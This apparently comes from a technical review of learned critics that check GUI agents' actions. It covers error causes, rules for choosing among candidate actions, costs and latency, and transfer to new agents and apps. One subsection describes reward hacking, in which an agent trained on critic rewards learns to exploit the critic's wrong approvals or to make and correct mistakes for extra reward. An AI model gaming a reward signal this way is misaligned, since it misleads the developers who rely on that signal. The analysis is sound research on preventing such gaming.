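Live results are also noisy. In Shang and colleagues' tests on 140 desktop tasks, one trained agent completed 40.6% in a single run but averaged 34.5% over three, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues report that their critic raised an agent's success on OSWorld from 29.2% to 31.0%, a difference of about seven tasks. Confirming an improvement of that size takes several runs.

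### What critics get wrong

Shang and colleagues looked into the causes of 65 errors on CUARewardBench. Their critic's reported accuracy implies that these were all the errors it made, 44 of them false acceptances and 21 false rejections:

| Cause | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the application | 27 | 41.5% | Expects to find cookie settings in the password manager |
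| Misread screen or interaction | 15 | 23.1% | Treats 3/1/2024 as later than 12/1/2024 |
| Missed constraint in the instruction | 12 | 18.5% | Ignores that an item has to be on sale |
| Overestimated contribution of a group of steps | 11 | 16.9% | Gives credit for resizing one layer when the task is to resize the whole image |

Unlike ICM, this critic judges a finished attempt. It divides the attempt into groups of steps that share a subgoal and scores both the actions and the groups. ICM doesn't score groups, so the last kind of error can't arise in the same form. Unfamiliarity with the application accounts for half of the other 54 errors. ICM would probably also make errors that are rare for this critic, because it has to predict what a button will do.

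The share of errors attributed to each cause varies with the critic and the categories used. *CUARewardBench* earlier examined 53 errors that another model, GLM-4.5V, made when judging whole attempts. It attributed 35.8% to faulty reasoning, 30.2% to misread screens, 17.0% to misunderstanding what the agent had done, and 15.1% to missing knowledge. In one case, the model first recognised that a setting was correct, then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion.

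If unfamiliar apps are a major cause of errors for step critics too, a test that uses the same apps as the training data will miss many of those errors.

### A short test protocol

1. **Split by app and by task.** Keep all the steps from one task on the same side of the split, and hold out some apps entirely. Report results for familiar and new apps separately.
2. **Have people label the test steps.** They should accept any valid route. Before revealing the next screen, ask them whether the action was reasonable, then record separately whether it turned out to help.
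3. **Report both error rates, with the number of steps behind each.** If the agent is right 90% of the time, 300 steps contain only about 30 mistakes, too few to measure false acceptance well. Label extra wrong steps from the same agent if necessary.
4. **Test at the agent's real base rate.** If the test set has extra wrong steps, use the two error rates and the real base rate to calculate how many rejections would be false alarms.
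5. **Look at rare screens separately.** Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, grouped screens by their function in two phone apps and one website and found that the least-visited quarter of the groups accounted for only 4% of steps. If payment screens are that rare, a critic could fail on all of them and its average would barely change.
6. **Run whole tasks live, with and without the critic, at least three times each.** Count completed tasks, extra steps and harmful actions, and use a check that played no part in training the critic.

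## Choosing actions with the critic's scores

To use a critic, a developer needs a rule that turns its scores into an action. Suppose the agent looks at the settings list three times and proposes these taps, in this order:

| Sample | Proposed tap | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Notifications" | 0.30 |
| 2 | "Accessibility" | 0.60 |
| 3 | "Display" | 0.85 |

On this phone, only "Display" leads to dark mode.

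### Take the highest score

Wang and colleagues use a best-of-N rule in GAIA. The system discards the candidate actions that ICM judges wrong (here, those scoring below 0.50) and executes the highest-scoring one left. If none is left, it executes the first one sampled. In the example, it discards "Notifications" and taps "Display".

Discarding candidates changes which action is executed only when all of them score below 0.50, because otherwise the highest-scored action is kept. When all of them score below 0.50, the system executes the first sample, even though the critic may have scored another candidate higher.

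The candidates must also differ for the critic's choice to matter. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged. For each token, they allowed only the 30 most probable options, and of those only the top few needed to cover 80% of the probability. These limits keep out bizarre actions but make the eight samples more alike.

### Reject and ask again

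Wu and colleagues have the agent propose one action at a time:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. If the critic accepts it, the system executes it.
3. If the critic rejects it, the agent proposes another, up to a maximum of three attempts. After that, execution goes ahead anyway.

In the example, the critic rejects "Notifications" and accepts "Accessibility" at 0.60. The agent never reaches "Display" because the rule selects the first acceptable action, even if a later one would be better.

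Resampling only when the critic rejects a step requires few samples if the agent is usually right. If 90% of the agent's proposals are correct and the critic correctly judges 83% of both correct and wrong steps, it rejects 24% of first proposals. The agent makes about 1.3 proposals per step on average, compared with eight in GAIA.

This procedure offers limited protection against irreversible errors, although Wu and colleagues present it as a way to prevent them. A deletion that the critic rejects three times can still go ahead. Their critic also accepted 183 of the 369 wrong steps in OS-Critic Bench. If an agent made three wrong proposals and the critic judged them independently at that rate, the critic would accept at least one 87% of the time.

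### Keep the agent's own choice unless another is clearly better

Fan and colleagues start from the action the agent would take without any random sampling. Let $p_0$ be the score of that action and $p^*$ the highest score among all the candidates. The system switches to the highest-scored candidate only if

$$p_0 < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad p^* - p_0 \ge m$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $m$ is a margin. With $\tau=0.80$ and $m=0.20$, an agent whose own choice is "Notifications" switches to "Display", which leads by 0.55. If its own choice were "Accessibility" and $\tau$ were 0.50, it would keep that choice, whereas GAIA's rule would switch.

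There are two reasons to favour the agent's own choice. First, the choice is evidence about which action is right, and the critic's score doesn't take it into account. Second, all scores contain some error, so the highest of nine is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

Fan and colleagues tried 45 combinations of $\tau$ and $m$ on labelled AndroidControl steps and kept the best one for each agent. The exact values don't seem to matter much, since with Jev as the critic, all 45 combinations did better than the agent alone for each of the three agents in their main comparison. For GUI-R1-3B, the rule also gave higher average step success than always choosing the highest-scoring action, while changing far fewer of the agent's actions.

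They also ran ICM-r2 under both this rule and GAIA's on 6,418 website steps from a dataset called Multimodal-Mind2Web, which allows a comparison of the rules with the critic held fixed:

| Agent | Alone | GAIA's rule | Override rule | At least one candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 38.0% | 43.6% | 45.3% | 63.2% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 47.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.3% | 27.5% | 30.8% | 38.2% |

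The override rule helped the weakest agent, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, most. The threshold chosen for this agent was 0.50 with no margin, so the override rule differs from GAIA's rule in only two situations. First, if the critic approves the agent's choice, the override rule keeps it even when another candidate scores higher. Second, if the critic rejects every candidate, the override rule takes the highest-scored one, while GAIA's rule keeps the agent's choice. The second difference probably explains most of the gap in results, because this agent's own choice is right less than a fifth of the time. A developer using GAIA's rule with a weak agent should fall back on the highest-scored candidate instead.

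### Let the costs set the threshold

So far, a deletion needs no higher score than a tap on a settings row. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is correct, $W$ the cost of executing a wrong action and $R$ the cost of needlessly refusing a correct one. Executing the action has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$, and refusing it has an expected cost of $pR$. Executing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+R}$$

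Suppose that a refusal makes the user spend 10 seconds confirming the action. Going back from the wrong settings page takes 5 seconds, and recreating a deleted file takes an hour:

| Action | Cost if wrong ($W$) | Cost of a needless refusal ($R$) | Execute above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a settings row | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.33 |
| Delete a file | 3,600 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.997 |

"Accessibility" and "Display" both pass the first threshold, and "Notifications" narrowly fails. This threshold only determines whether an action is safe enough to execute, so the developer still has to combine it with one of the other rules to choose the best action. With GAIA's rule, the agent taps "Display". If the task were to delete a file and the right button scored 0.95, the system would ask the user first.

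The formula assumes that refusing a wrong action takes no time. If the agent asks the user a question every time it refuses, each refusal takes 10 seconds whether or not the action was right, and the threshold becomes $1-R/W$. This is still 0.997 for the deletion, but it is negative for the settings tap, so asking about the tap is never worth the time.

A threshold of 0.997 is only meaningful if the score is a very accurate probability. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such actions are wrong, a developer would need about 1,000 labelled examples with no mistakes. Few developers will have that many labelled deletions, and asking the user before each one is simpler. The system also has to recognise that an action is a deletion, which it can't tell from ICM's score. A program could look for words such as "Delete" or "Pay" under the tap, though it would miss a bin icon with no label.

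### GAIA's results with the agents that supplied its data

With eight candidates per step, ICM raised the step success of both UI-TARS agents considerably. These AndroidControl figures are for agents that received only the overall goal:

| Agent and test | Alone | With ICM | With ICM-r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5, GUI-Odyssey | 32.9% | 47.8% | 50.2% |
| UI-TARS 1.5, AndroidControl | 55.8% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
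| UI-TARS 1.0, GUI-Odyssey | 43.3% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| UI-TARS 1.0, AndroidControl | 58.2% | 67.5% | 67.1% |

Both agents had supplied actions for ICM's training, and agents that had supplied none gained less. Most of the improvement came from the first critic. The second round added between 1.0 and 2.4 points in three of the four tests and slightly lowered the result in the other.

The critic's accuracy barely changed between the rounds, from 83.19% to 83.56%. Step success can still rise, because the agent's choice among candidates depends on the order of their scores. Suppose ICM gives a correct tap 0.70 and an incorrect one 0.75, while ICM-r2 gives them 0.80 and 0.60. Both critics label both taps "correct", so their accuracy is the same, but the agent chooses the correct tap only when it uses ICM-r2's scores.

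Some of the 2.4-point gain in the second round may come from learning demonstrators' habits rather than from better judgment. For UI-TARS 1.5 on GUI-Odyssey, the share of steps with the right action type rose by 2.0 points, while the share of clicks on target rose by only 0.6. The two Back buttons in Wang and colleagues' example count as different action types, so a model could match more action types by learning which button demonstrators usually press.

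The first-round gain also depends on how well the agent performs alone. UI-TARS normally receives up to five earlier screenshots, but Wang and colleagues gave it only a text description of earlier steps to keep the set-up simple. Without a critic, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 62.3% on AndroidControl in Chen and colleagues' tests, compared with 55.8% in Wang and colleagues' tests. With a critic, the two teams' results were almost the same, at 65.9% and 65.6%. The teams scored actions somewhat differently, so this comparison is rough, but ICM might have added less to an agent with its usual inputs.

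Sampling eight actions might also produce some of the gain without a trained critic. Wang and colleagues' main results compare the guided agent with the agent alone, not with a simpler way of choosing among the same candidates. Evidence from other papers is mixed. When Chen and colleagues ranked three candidates by the agent's own probabilities, step success rose from 62.3% to 64.8%, compared with 65.2% when their critic did the ranking. They call the gain from using probabilities minor, but it was 2.5 points, and the critic's was 2.9. For GUI-R1-3B, Fan and colleagues found that a majority vote added only 0.8 points, while choosing by Jev's scores added 4.7. A vote takes almost no computation, so tests of a critic should include one for comparison.

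### How much more candidates can help

A critic can only choose a right action if the agent proposes one. With N candidates, step success is

$$S_N = c_N \times h_N$$

where $c_N$ is the share of steps with at least one right candidate, and $h_N$ is the share of those steps at which the critic picks a right one. Since $h_N$ can't exceed 1, $c_N$ is the ceiling.

Sampling more candidates raises the highest accuracy a critic can reach by much less than it would if the agent's errors were independent. GUI-R1-3B is right at 38.0% of the Mind2Web steps. If nine candidates were each right that often, independently, at least one would be right at 98.6% of steps. The actual figure is 63.2%, because an agent that misunderstands a screen tends to repeat its mistake. A critic that only selects among those candidates can't fix the remaining 37% of steps. ICM-r2 with the override rule picked a right action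 at 72% of the steps that had one, which gives the 45.3% in the table.

As N grows, $c_N$ rises but $h_N$ tends to fall, because each extra wrong candidate gives the critic another chance to make a mistake. Suppose one candidate is right and each wrong one has a 5% chance of outscoring it. The critic then picks the right one 95% of the time with two candidates, 70% with eight, and 46% with sixteen. The real decline is less steep because many wrong candidates are the same tap and get the same score.

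Chen and colleagues' results level off as this would predict:

| Candidates per step | Whole action right | Right action type |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 62.3% | 77.4% |
| 3 | 65.2% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 65.9% | 81.7% |
| 16 | 65.9% | 81.5% |

Fan and colleagues likewise found no further gain beyond eight samples. Five to eight candidates therefore seem enough for these agents.

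Extra candidates are a bigger problem when the critic is supposed to stop the agent. A critic that catches 83% of wrong actions accepts a given wrong action 17% of the time. If all eight candidates are wrong in different ways and the critic judges them independently, it accepts at least one 77% of the time. The system then executes a wrong action instead of asking the user. For risky actions, it would be sensible to choose the best candidate first and then have a different critic or the user check it.

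### What the extra judgments cost in time

Wang and colleagues measured how long each part of a step takes, running the agent's samples together and spreading the critic's work over several GPUs:

| Candidates (N) | Agent | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 s | 0.47 s | 1.49 s |
| 2 | 1.09 s | 0.67 s | 1.76 s |
| 4 | 1.13 s | 1.10 s | 2.23 s |
| 8 | 1.26 s | 1.99 s | 3.25 s |

They write that most of the time goes to the agent's sampling rather than to the critic. In the table, this is true for up to four candidates, though only barely at four. At eight, the setting they used for their main results, the critic takes 61% of the time and accounts for 86% of the increase in time from one candidate to eight.

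GAIA's reported time for eight candidates is about 2.2 times its time for one, but the time for one includes a call to the critic. That call is unnecessary because GAIA executes a lone candidate whatever its score. A step with eight candidates takes 3.2 times as long as a step by the agent alone. Over fifteen steps, the critic and the extra samples add about 34 seconds, which a user might accept for booking a train but not for turning on dark mode.

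Scoring identical proposals only once saves time. Fan and colleagues merge taps that fall in the same cell of a 100 by 100 grid, which reduced nine proposals to 4.7 distinct ones on average. If the agent is a commercial model, the provider can generate samples in parallel, so taking more samples adds little waiting time. It still costs more, because each sample takes 1,000 to 2,000 input tokens in GAIA's set-up, or up to 16,000 for eight samples.

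#### Why V-Droid can score fifty actions in under a second

Dai and colleagues' V-Droid judges about 50 actions per step but takes only 0.7 seconds per decision on two consumer GPUs. Like ICM, it needs only one output token per action, and it judges many actions in parallel.

The system also uses prefix caching to avoid processing the same text 50 times. All the prompts start with the same goal, history and screen description, and differ only in the final question about the action. The system processes the shared part once, stores the intermediate results and reuses them for every action. On a single RTX 4090, this reduced the decision time from 7.8 seconds to 1.0.

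Of the 0.7 seconds, scoring takes 0.44 and filling in details such as the text to type takes an average of 0.30. A whole step still takes 4.3 seconds, because GPT-4 spends about three seconds updating the summary of earlier steps. Until something replaces that summary, a faster verifier would make little noticeable difference to the length of a step.

ICM can reuse much less. Its prompt gives the proposed action before the screenshot, and the red circle makes the screenshot different for each tap, so the system has to process thousands of image patches again for every candidate. A developer could instead start the prompt with an unmarked screenshot that all the candidates share, then add the action and a small marked crop. This should be faster, but the critic would need training on the new format, and nobody has shown that it would be as accurate.

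### Results on live tasks

When an agent still makes many mistakes, an improvement in step success leads to a smaller improvement in whole-task success. With Jev, GUI-R1-3B gained about five points in step success on AndroidControl, but the share of tasks in which it got every step right rose only from 8.6% to 11.2%. This test used recorded screens, whereas in a live environment an agent can recover from mistakes but can also end up on screens that no demonstrator reached.

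Wu and colleagues tested their critic, OS-Oracle-7B, live on desktops and phones using the reject-and-ask-again rule. They compared it with GUI-Critic-R1 and GPT-4o in the same role:

| Agent and environment | No critic | OS-Oracle-7B | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 29.2% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidWorld | 31.6% | 33.6% | 31.0% | 30.2% |
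| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 5.0% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 31.9% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

The gains for UI-TARS are about seven desktop tasks and two phone tasks, which could be due to chance. A bad critic can cause a larger loss. With GUI-Critic-R1, which was trained mostly on phone data, the agent completed about 18 fewer desktop tasks than with no critic.

Wu and colleagues think UI-TARS gained little because it follows instructions poorly and so can't use a critic's feedback. They point to the larger gains for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which they call a stronger general-purpose agent. But on its own, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed fewer tasks than UI-TARS in both environments, so it also had more mistakes to correct.

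One way to separate these explanations is to help UI-TARS without giving it criticism to read. Chen and colleagues did this on AndroidWorld by sampling three actions at each step and executing the one their critic, GUI-Shepherd, scored highest. Task success rose from 32.8% to 37.9%, a gain of six tasks out of 116. This gives some support to Wu and colleagues' explanation, since the same agent gained more when it didn't have to respond to criticism. But the critics were different, and half of GUI-Shepherd's training data came from AndroidWorld.

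### Using the critic to train the agent

A critic's scores can also serve as rewards during the agent's training. This slows training, but the finished agent doesn't need the critic, so each step takes no longer than before.

Chen and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AndroidWorld with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can change the agent. The agent attempted eight tasks at a time on simulated phones, with up to 15 steps per task. The reward for the action $a_t$ on screen $s_t$, given the instruction $I$, was

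$$r_t = w_p\,R_{\text{critic}}(I,s_t,a_t)+w_f\,R_{\text{format}}(a_t)$$

where $R_{\text{critic}}$ is GUI-Shepherd's verdict, $R_{\text{format}}$ penalises output that the system can't read as an action, and $w_p$ and $w_f$ are weights. For comparison, they also trained the agent with a reward at the end of each attempt that depended on whether it had completed the task:

| Training or use of the critic | Task success | Tasks completed |
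|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 32.8% | 38 |
| Critic chooses among three actions | 37.9% | 44 |
| PPO, reward for the outcome | 37.0% | 43 |
| PPO, critic's reward at each step | 40.5% | 47 |

Step rewards did best, as expected if they help the agent learn which of its actions were good, but they beat outcome rewards by only four tasks. GUI-Shepherd also supplied the initial weights of the value model, which PPO uses to predict future rewards, so the step rewards may not account for the whole lead.

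On AndroidControl's recorded steps, training with the critic's rewards raised step success from 62.3% to 64.5%, less than the 65.8% from choosing among five candidates. In another test on those recordings, Chen and colleagues compared the critic's rewards with ones calculated from the recorded actions, which they treat as an upper bound. The critic's rewards produced about 85% as much improvement in choosing the right type of action, but took 375 training steps instead of 200. The calculated rewards covered only the action type and any typed text, so a reward that also included where a tap landed might have done better than this supposed upper bound.

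#### Filtering an agent's training data

Wu and colleagues used their critic, OS-Oracle-7B, more cautiously, to remove bad examples before training. Two agents attempted phone tasks that GPT-4o had written, producing 10,000 steps. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all of these steps and another on only the steps the critic approved. Before this training, the model completed 10.34% of tasks on AndroidWorld. The copy trained on all the steps completed 12.07%, and the copy trained on the approved steps completed 15.52%.

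The gain from filtering the data is again four tasks. Wu and colleagues also made two passes over the filtered data and one over the full set, to keep the total amount of training similar, so repetition could explain some of the gain. Training for two passes on a random sample of steps as large as the filtered set would test this.

#### When the agent learns to please the critic

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more common, including those the critic wrongly approves. If a critic has learned from a 14% tolerance that taps near "Display" are usually fine, training with its scores does little to improve the agent's aim. Wrong approvals may partly explain why the judge's pass rate rose about six times as much as the pass rate on OSWorld's own checks when Wan and colleagues trained desktop agents with CUAJudge.

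Even a critic that judges every step correctly can reward the wrong behaviour. PPO trains the agent to increase its total reward over an attempt, with later rewards counting slightly less. Suppose a correct step earns 1 and a wrong step earns 0. An agent that taps "Display", turns on dark mode and stops earns 3. If it first taps "Notifications" and goes back, it earns 4, because the mistake earns 0 and correcting it earns 1. Making and fixing mistakes therefore earns more than doing the task directly, unless each step's reward counts for less than about 82% as much as the previous step's. Giving −1 for a wrong step removes the extra reward, and a large reward for completing the task gives the agent an incentive to finish.

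Chen and colleagues' agent improved on AndroidWorld's own checks, so it did more than exploit the critic. But they trained it on AndroidWorld without a KL penalty, which discourages an agent from moving far from its original behaviour. Longer training without one would give the agent more opportunity to find the critic's weaknesses. A developer should regularly check task success with a program or a person, and stop training if the critic's rewards keep rising while task success doesn't. Retraining the critic on some of the agent's new actions, labelled by people, should also help.

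Using the same critic to train an agent and then to check its actions before execution is also risky. The trained agent's remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that the critic scores as correct, so the check will catch fewer of them.

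## Whether a critic works on other agents, apps and datasets

ICM's largest gains came with the two UI-TARS agents that had supplied its training examples, on test steps from the same two datasets. Developers will usually want more than that. They may replace the agent, install an app that nobody recorded, or move from phones to laptops. Each change affects the critic differently and needs its own test:

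| What is new | What changes for the critic | A convincing test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Which mistakes it makes, and how often | The same screens, with an unrelated agent that supplied no training steps |
| The app | Layouts, labels and what the buttons do | The same agent and dataset, with whole apps held out of training |
| The dataset or platform | Usually all of the above, plus the action format and the labelling rule | New recordings with human labels, or live tasks |

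There is little reason to train a critic if it only beats the agent alone. It should also beat a majority vote among the agent's candidate steps, which needs no critic, and scoring by a model that wasn't trained as a critic.

### Agents that supplied no training data

Wang and colleagues tested ICM with three agents whose actions they hadn't used in training. This is the agents' step success when they received only the overall goal:

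| Agent | AndroidControl: alone | With ICM | With ICM-r2 | GUI-Odyssey: alone | With ICM | With ICM-r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 11.4% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 60.6% | 63.4% | 63.8% | 40.2% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
| Doubao | 62.4% | 64.4% | 66.0% | 43.8% | 46.9% | 47.9% |

ICM improved all three agents on both datasets, but by an average of only 2.9 points on each. It added about 9 points on AndroidControl and 13 on GUI-Odyssey for the UI-TARS agents.

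Only GPT-4o has no obvious connection to the critic, ICM. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B to make ICM, and they identify Doubao, a commercial model, as the closed version of UI-TARS 1.5. Being related to the training agents doesn't seem to have helped Doubao, which gained about as little as the other two models.

Part of the gap may exist because some agents had more room to improve than others. The open UI-TARS agents ran without the earlier screenshots they normally receive. On its own, the open version of UI-TARS 1.5 was 6.6 points behind Doubao on AndroidControl and 10.9 behind on GUI-Odyssey. With ICM-r2, it was 0.4 points behind on AndroidControl and 2.3 ahead on GUI-Odyssey.

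The second round of training helped unfamiliar agents as much as familiar ones. ICM-r2 beat ICM in all six comparisons in the table, by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for the UI-TARS agents. It therefore learned something that wasn't specific to UI-TARS. Some of this may be better judgment, and some may be knowledge of the demonstrators' habits, which would raise any agent's score on these recordings.

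A critic can only choose among the actions an agent proposes, as GPT-4o's results show. On GUI-Odyssey, ICM raised the share of steps with the right action type from 36.6% to 42.9%, but the share of clicks on target fell from 11.6% to 10.0%. GPT-4o was very bad at aiming, and if all eight of its proposed taps miss, ICM can't pick a good one.

A fairer way to compare agents is to ask how many of the fixable steps the critic fixed. If $S_1$ is the agent's step success alone, $S_N$ is its step success with the critic, and $c_N$ is the share of steps with at least one right candidate, this is

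$$\frac{S_N-S_1}{c_N-S_1}$$

If a critic raises an agent's step accuracy from 50% to 55%, it has achieved half of the possible improvement when the candidates include a correct action at 60% of steps, but only an eighth when they include one at 90% of steps.

### One critic with two live agents

Lee and colleagues ran several critics live with two agents, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini-3-Flash. They used 154 website tasks, the 138 phone tasks of AndroidLab, and a set of Windows tasks called WindowsAgentArena. One critic was GUI-Critic-R1, which Wanyan and colleagues had trained for phones. Another was an untrained Qwen3-VL-32B with a published prompt for critics. The table gives task success:

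| Agent | Critic | Websites | Phones | Windows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 13.0% | 44.2% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | GUI-Critic-R1 | 13.6% | 49.3% | 34.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Untrained Qwen3-VL-32B | 16.9% | 46.9% | 33.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Lee and colleagues' critic | 25.3% | 51.5% | 38.0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | None | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
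| Gemini-3-Flash | GUI-Critic-R1 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Untrained Qwen3-VL-32B | 29.9% | 55.8% | 37.9% | 41.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Lee and colleagues' critic | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% |

Qwen completed seven more of the phone tasks with GUI-Critic-R1, while Gemini completed six fewer. The apps and the critic were the same for both, so unfamiliar screens can't explain the difference.

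Differences in how often the agents' steps are correct might explain the result. On OS-Critic Bench, GUI-Critic-R1 rejected 11% of correct steps and caught 30% of wrong ones. At those rates, about 35% of its rejections would be false alarms if 60% of an agent's steps were correct, and about 77% would be if 90% were correct. Lee and colleagues don't report how often each agent's steps were correct, but Gemini completed more tasks without a critic, so it probably received more false alarms. A false alarm also does more harm here than in GAIA, because the agent has to respond to written criticism of a good action.

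But base rates can't be the whole explanation. Gemini lost the most tasks on websites (13), even though it started with a lower success rate there than on phones or Windows. Lee and colleagues blame poor visual grounding (the critic can't reliably tell what a click will hit on a crowded page) and the lack of a good record of past steps. Both are plausible for a critic trained mainly on phones.

Their own critic raised both agents' success on all three platforms, so even a strong agent can benefit from a critic. Much of the improvement came from the critic's running summary of progress, but on websites its checks alone raised Gemini's success by about five points.

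The critic was trained on recordings from websites, phones and desktops, so Lee and colleagues overstate these results when they describe them as strong cross-platform generalization. The results are better evidence that the critic works with other agents. Qwen3-VL-32B generated the flawed actions and explanations in the training data and Gemini contributed nothing, yet Gemini gained more (9.0 points on average, compared with 7.3).

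### Apps left out of training

ICM's published results don't show how well it handles new apps. AndroidControl's test set has a separate group of demonstrations for apps that aren't in its training data, but Wang and colleagues' main results give a single figure for the whole test set. Scoring that group separately would be an easy way to find out. GUI-Critic-R1 was tested on only 114 steps from new apps, where it beat its untrained base model by two.

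The best evidence comes from V-Droid, the phone agent that scores every action on a list. Dai and colleagues excluded all the apps in two benchmarks from its training data. These were AndroidLab, which covers nine everyday apps such as maps and calendars, and MobileAgentBench, which has 100 tasks in ten open-source apps. They count the third benchmark, AndroidWorld, as familiar territory:

| Benchmark | Apps | V-Droid's task success | Best earlier agent |
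|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | familiar | 59.5% | 54.3% |
| AndroidLab | new | 38.3% | 36.2% |
| MobileAgentBench | new | 49.0% | 40.0% |

V-Droid did worse on the two benchmarks with new apps, but so did the best earlier agents, which suggests that those benchmarks are harder. V-Droid still beat the earlier agents on both. This comparison is rough because Dai and colleagues took the earlier agents' results from other papers, and the set of competing agents differed between benchmarks.

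As V-Droid's training data grew from 9,000 pairs to 110,000, its success rate rose from 15.0% to 59.5% on AndroidWorld, which uses familiar apps, and from 17.0% to 49.0% on MobileAgentBench, which uses apps it had never seen. The gain on unseen apps was about 70% as large, so most of what V-Droid learned wasn't tied to particular apps. Dai and colleagues added new apps and tasks along with the extra pairs, eventually covering more than 90 apps, so it isn't clear whether the amount of data or its variety mattered more.

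Two examples from V-Droid suggest that knowledge of what a particular gesture does may not carry over to a new app, although general habits such as going back after a mistake work in any app. In an unfamiliar file manager, V-Droid had to check the properties of a text file. It wrongly tapped the file, then went back and long-pressed it to open the right menu. In another task it had to share a file and again tapped it instead of long-pressing, but this time it failed.

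V-Droid differs from ICM in ways that limit the comparison. It reads a text list of the elements on the screen, so even in a new app it sees a "Share" button listed by name, while ICM may have to interpret an unfamiliar icon. V-Droid's scores are also for a whole agent, not for a critic added to one. Newer agents have scored higher without a critic. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 44.2% of the AndroidLab tasks and Gemini-3-Flash 58.0%, though they worked from screenshots and the set-ups differed.

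### Finding a named element on any screen

Wang and colleagues also tested ICM on ScreenSpotV2, a dataset of phone, desktop and website screens that they hadn't used for training. Each test is a single step, in which the agent has to click the element that fits an instruction:

| Agent | Alone | With ICM | With ICM-r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.0% | 70.4% | 71.1% |
| UI-TARS 1.0 | 88.1% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
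| UI-TARS 1.5 | 90.8% | 90.2% | 91.0% |

ICM was trained only on data from Android devices, but it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on every platform. For elements with text, accuracy rose by 3.1 points on phones, 7.3 on desktops and 5.5 on websites. For icons, it rose by 10.4, 5.0 and 2.9 points. UI-TARS 1.5 was already right nine times in ten and lost 0.6 points with ICM, mostly on website icons. ICM-r2 reversed the loss, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

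These results don't include a majority vote. Fan and colleagues ran one on the original ScreenSpot, with ICM-r2 and other ways of choosing among the same nine candidates:

| How the system chooses | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 81.7% | 85.8% | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% | 87.1% | 66.6% |
| ICM-r2 | 81.8% | 86.1% | 71.5% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 87.1% | 67.4% |
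| Jev | 88.1% | 89.2% | 79.4% |

ICM-r2 helped the weakest agent a lot but barely changed the results of the two GUI-R1 agents, which did better with a simple vote. One likely reason is the 14% tolerance in ICM's training labels, under which a tap on the next row could count as correct. ScreenSpot requires a click to land inside the target's box, and ICM's training did little to teach it to distinguish such clicks from near misses.

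### From phones to websites

Website tasks are a harder test of transfer, because the critic has to judge whether an action is a sensible next step on an unfamiliar kind of page. Fan and colleagues ran ICM-r2 on Multimodal-Mind2Web, using the weights that Wang and colleagues released and the input format of ICM's own data. A step counts as correct only if the action lands inside the correct element, the operation is correct, and any text matches the recording, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

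They chose this dataset partly because ICM-r2 had an advantage on AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, which it had been trained on. They also found that 62 of the 1,393 distinct AndroidControl test instructions they used appear word for word in ICM-r2's released training data. This small overlap could slightly inflate ICM-r2's results on AndroidControl.

The website results below use whichever of GAIA's rule and Fan and colleagues' override rule worked better for ICM-r2 with each agent:

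| How the system chooses | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 38.0% | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.5% | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| Region vote | 42.5% | 50.3% | 23.1% |
| ICM-r2 | 45.3% | 50.3% | 30.8% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 39.3% | 48.5% | 26.6% |
| *GUI-Actor*'s click checker | 35.9% | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.0% | 49.5% | 28.4% |
| Jev | 50.8% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
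| At least one candidate right | 63.2% | 68.1% | 38.2% |

The region vote picks the click closest to the centre of the area where most of the clicks fall. All the trained critics and judges received a screenshot with the proposed click marked on it.

ICM-r2 improved all three agents, although its training data included nothing from them or from the platform, which shows real transfer. But with GUI-R1-7B it did no better than the region vote, and with GUI-R1-3B it did slightly worse than an untrained model of about the same size. Jev, which Fan and colleagues also didn't train, did better than ICM-r2 with every agent.

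ICM-r2 fixed 29% of the fixable steps with GUI-R1-3B, 12% with GUI-R1-7B and 61% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Jev fixed 51%, 28% and 70% respectively. GUI-R1-7B seems to be the hardest agent to help, perhaps because the mistakes it still makes look more convincing.

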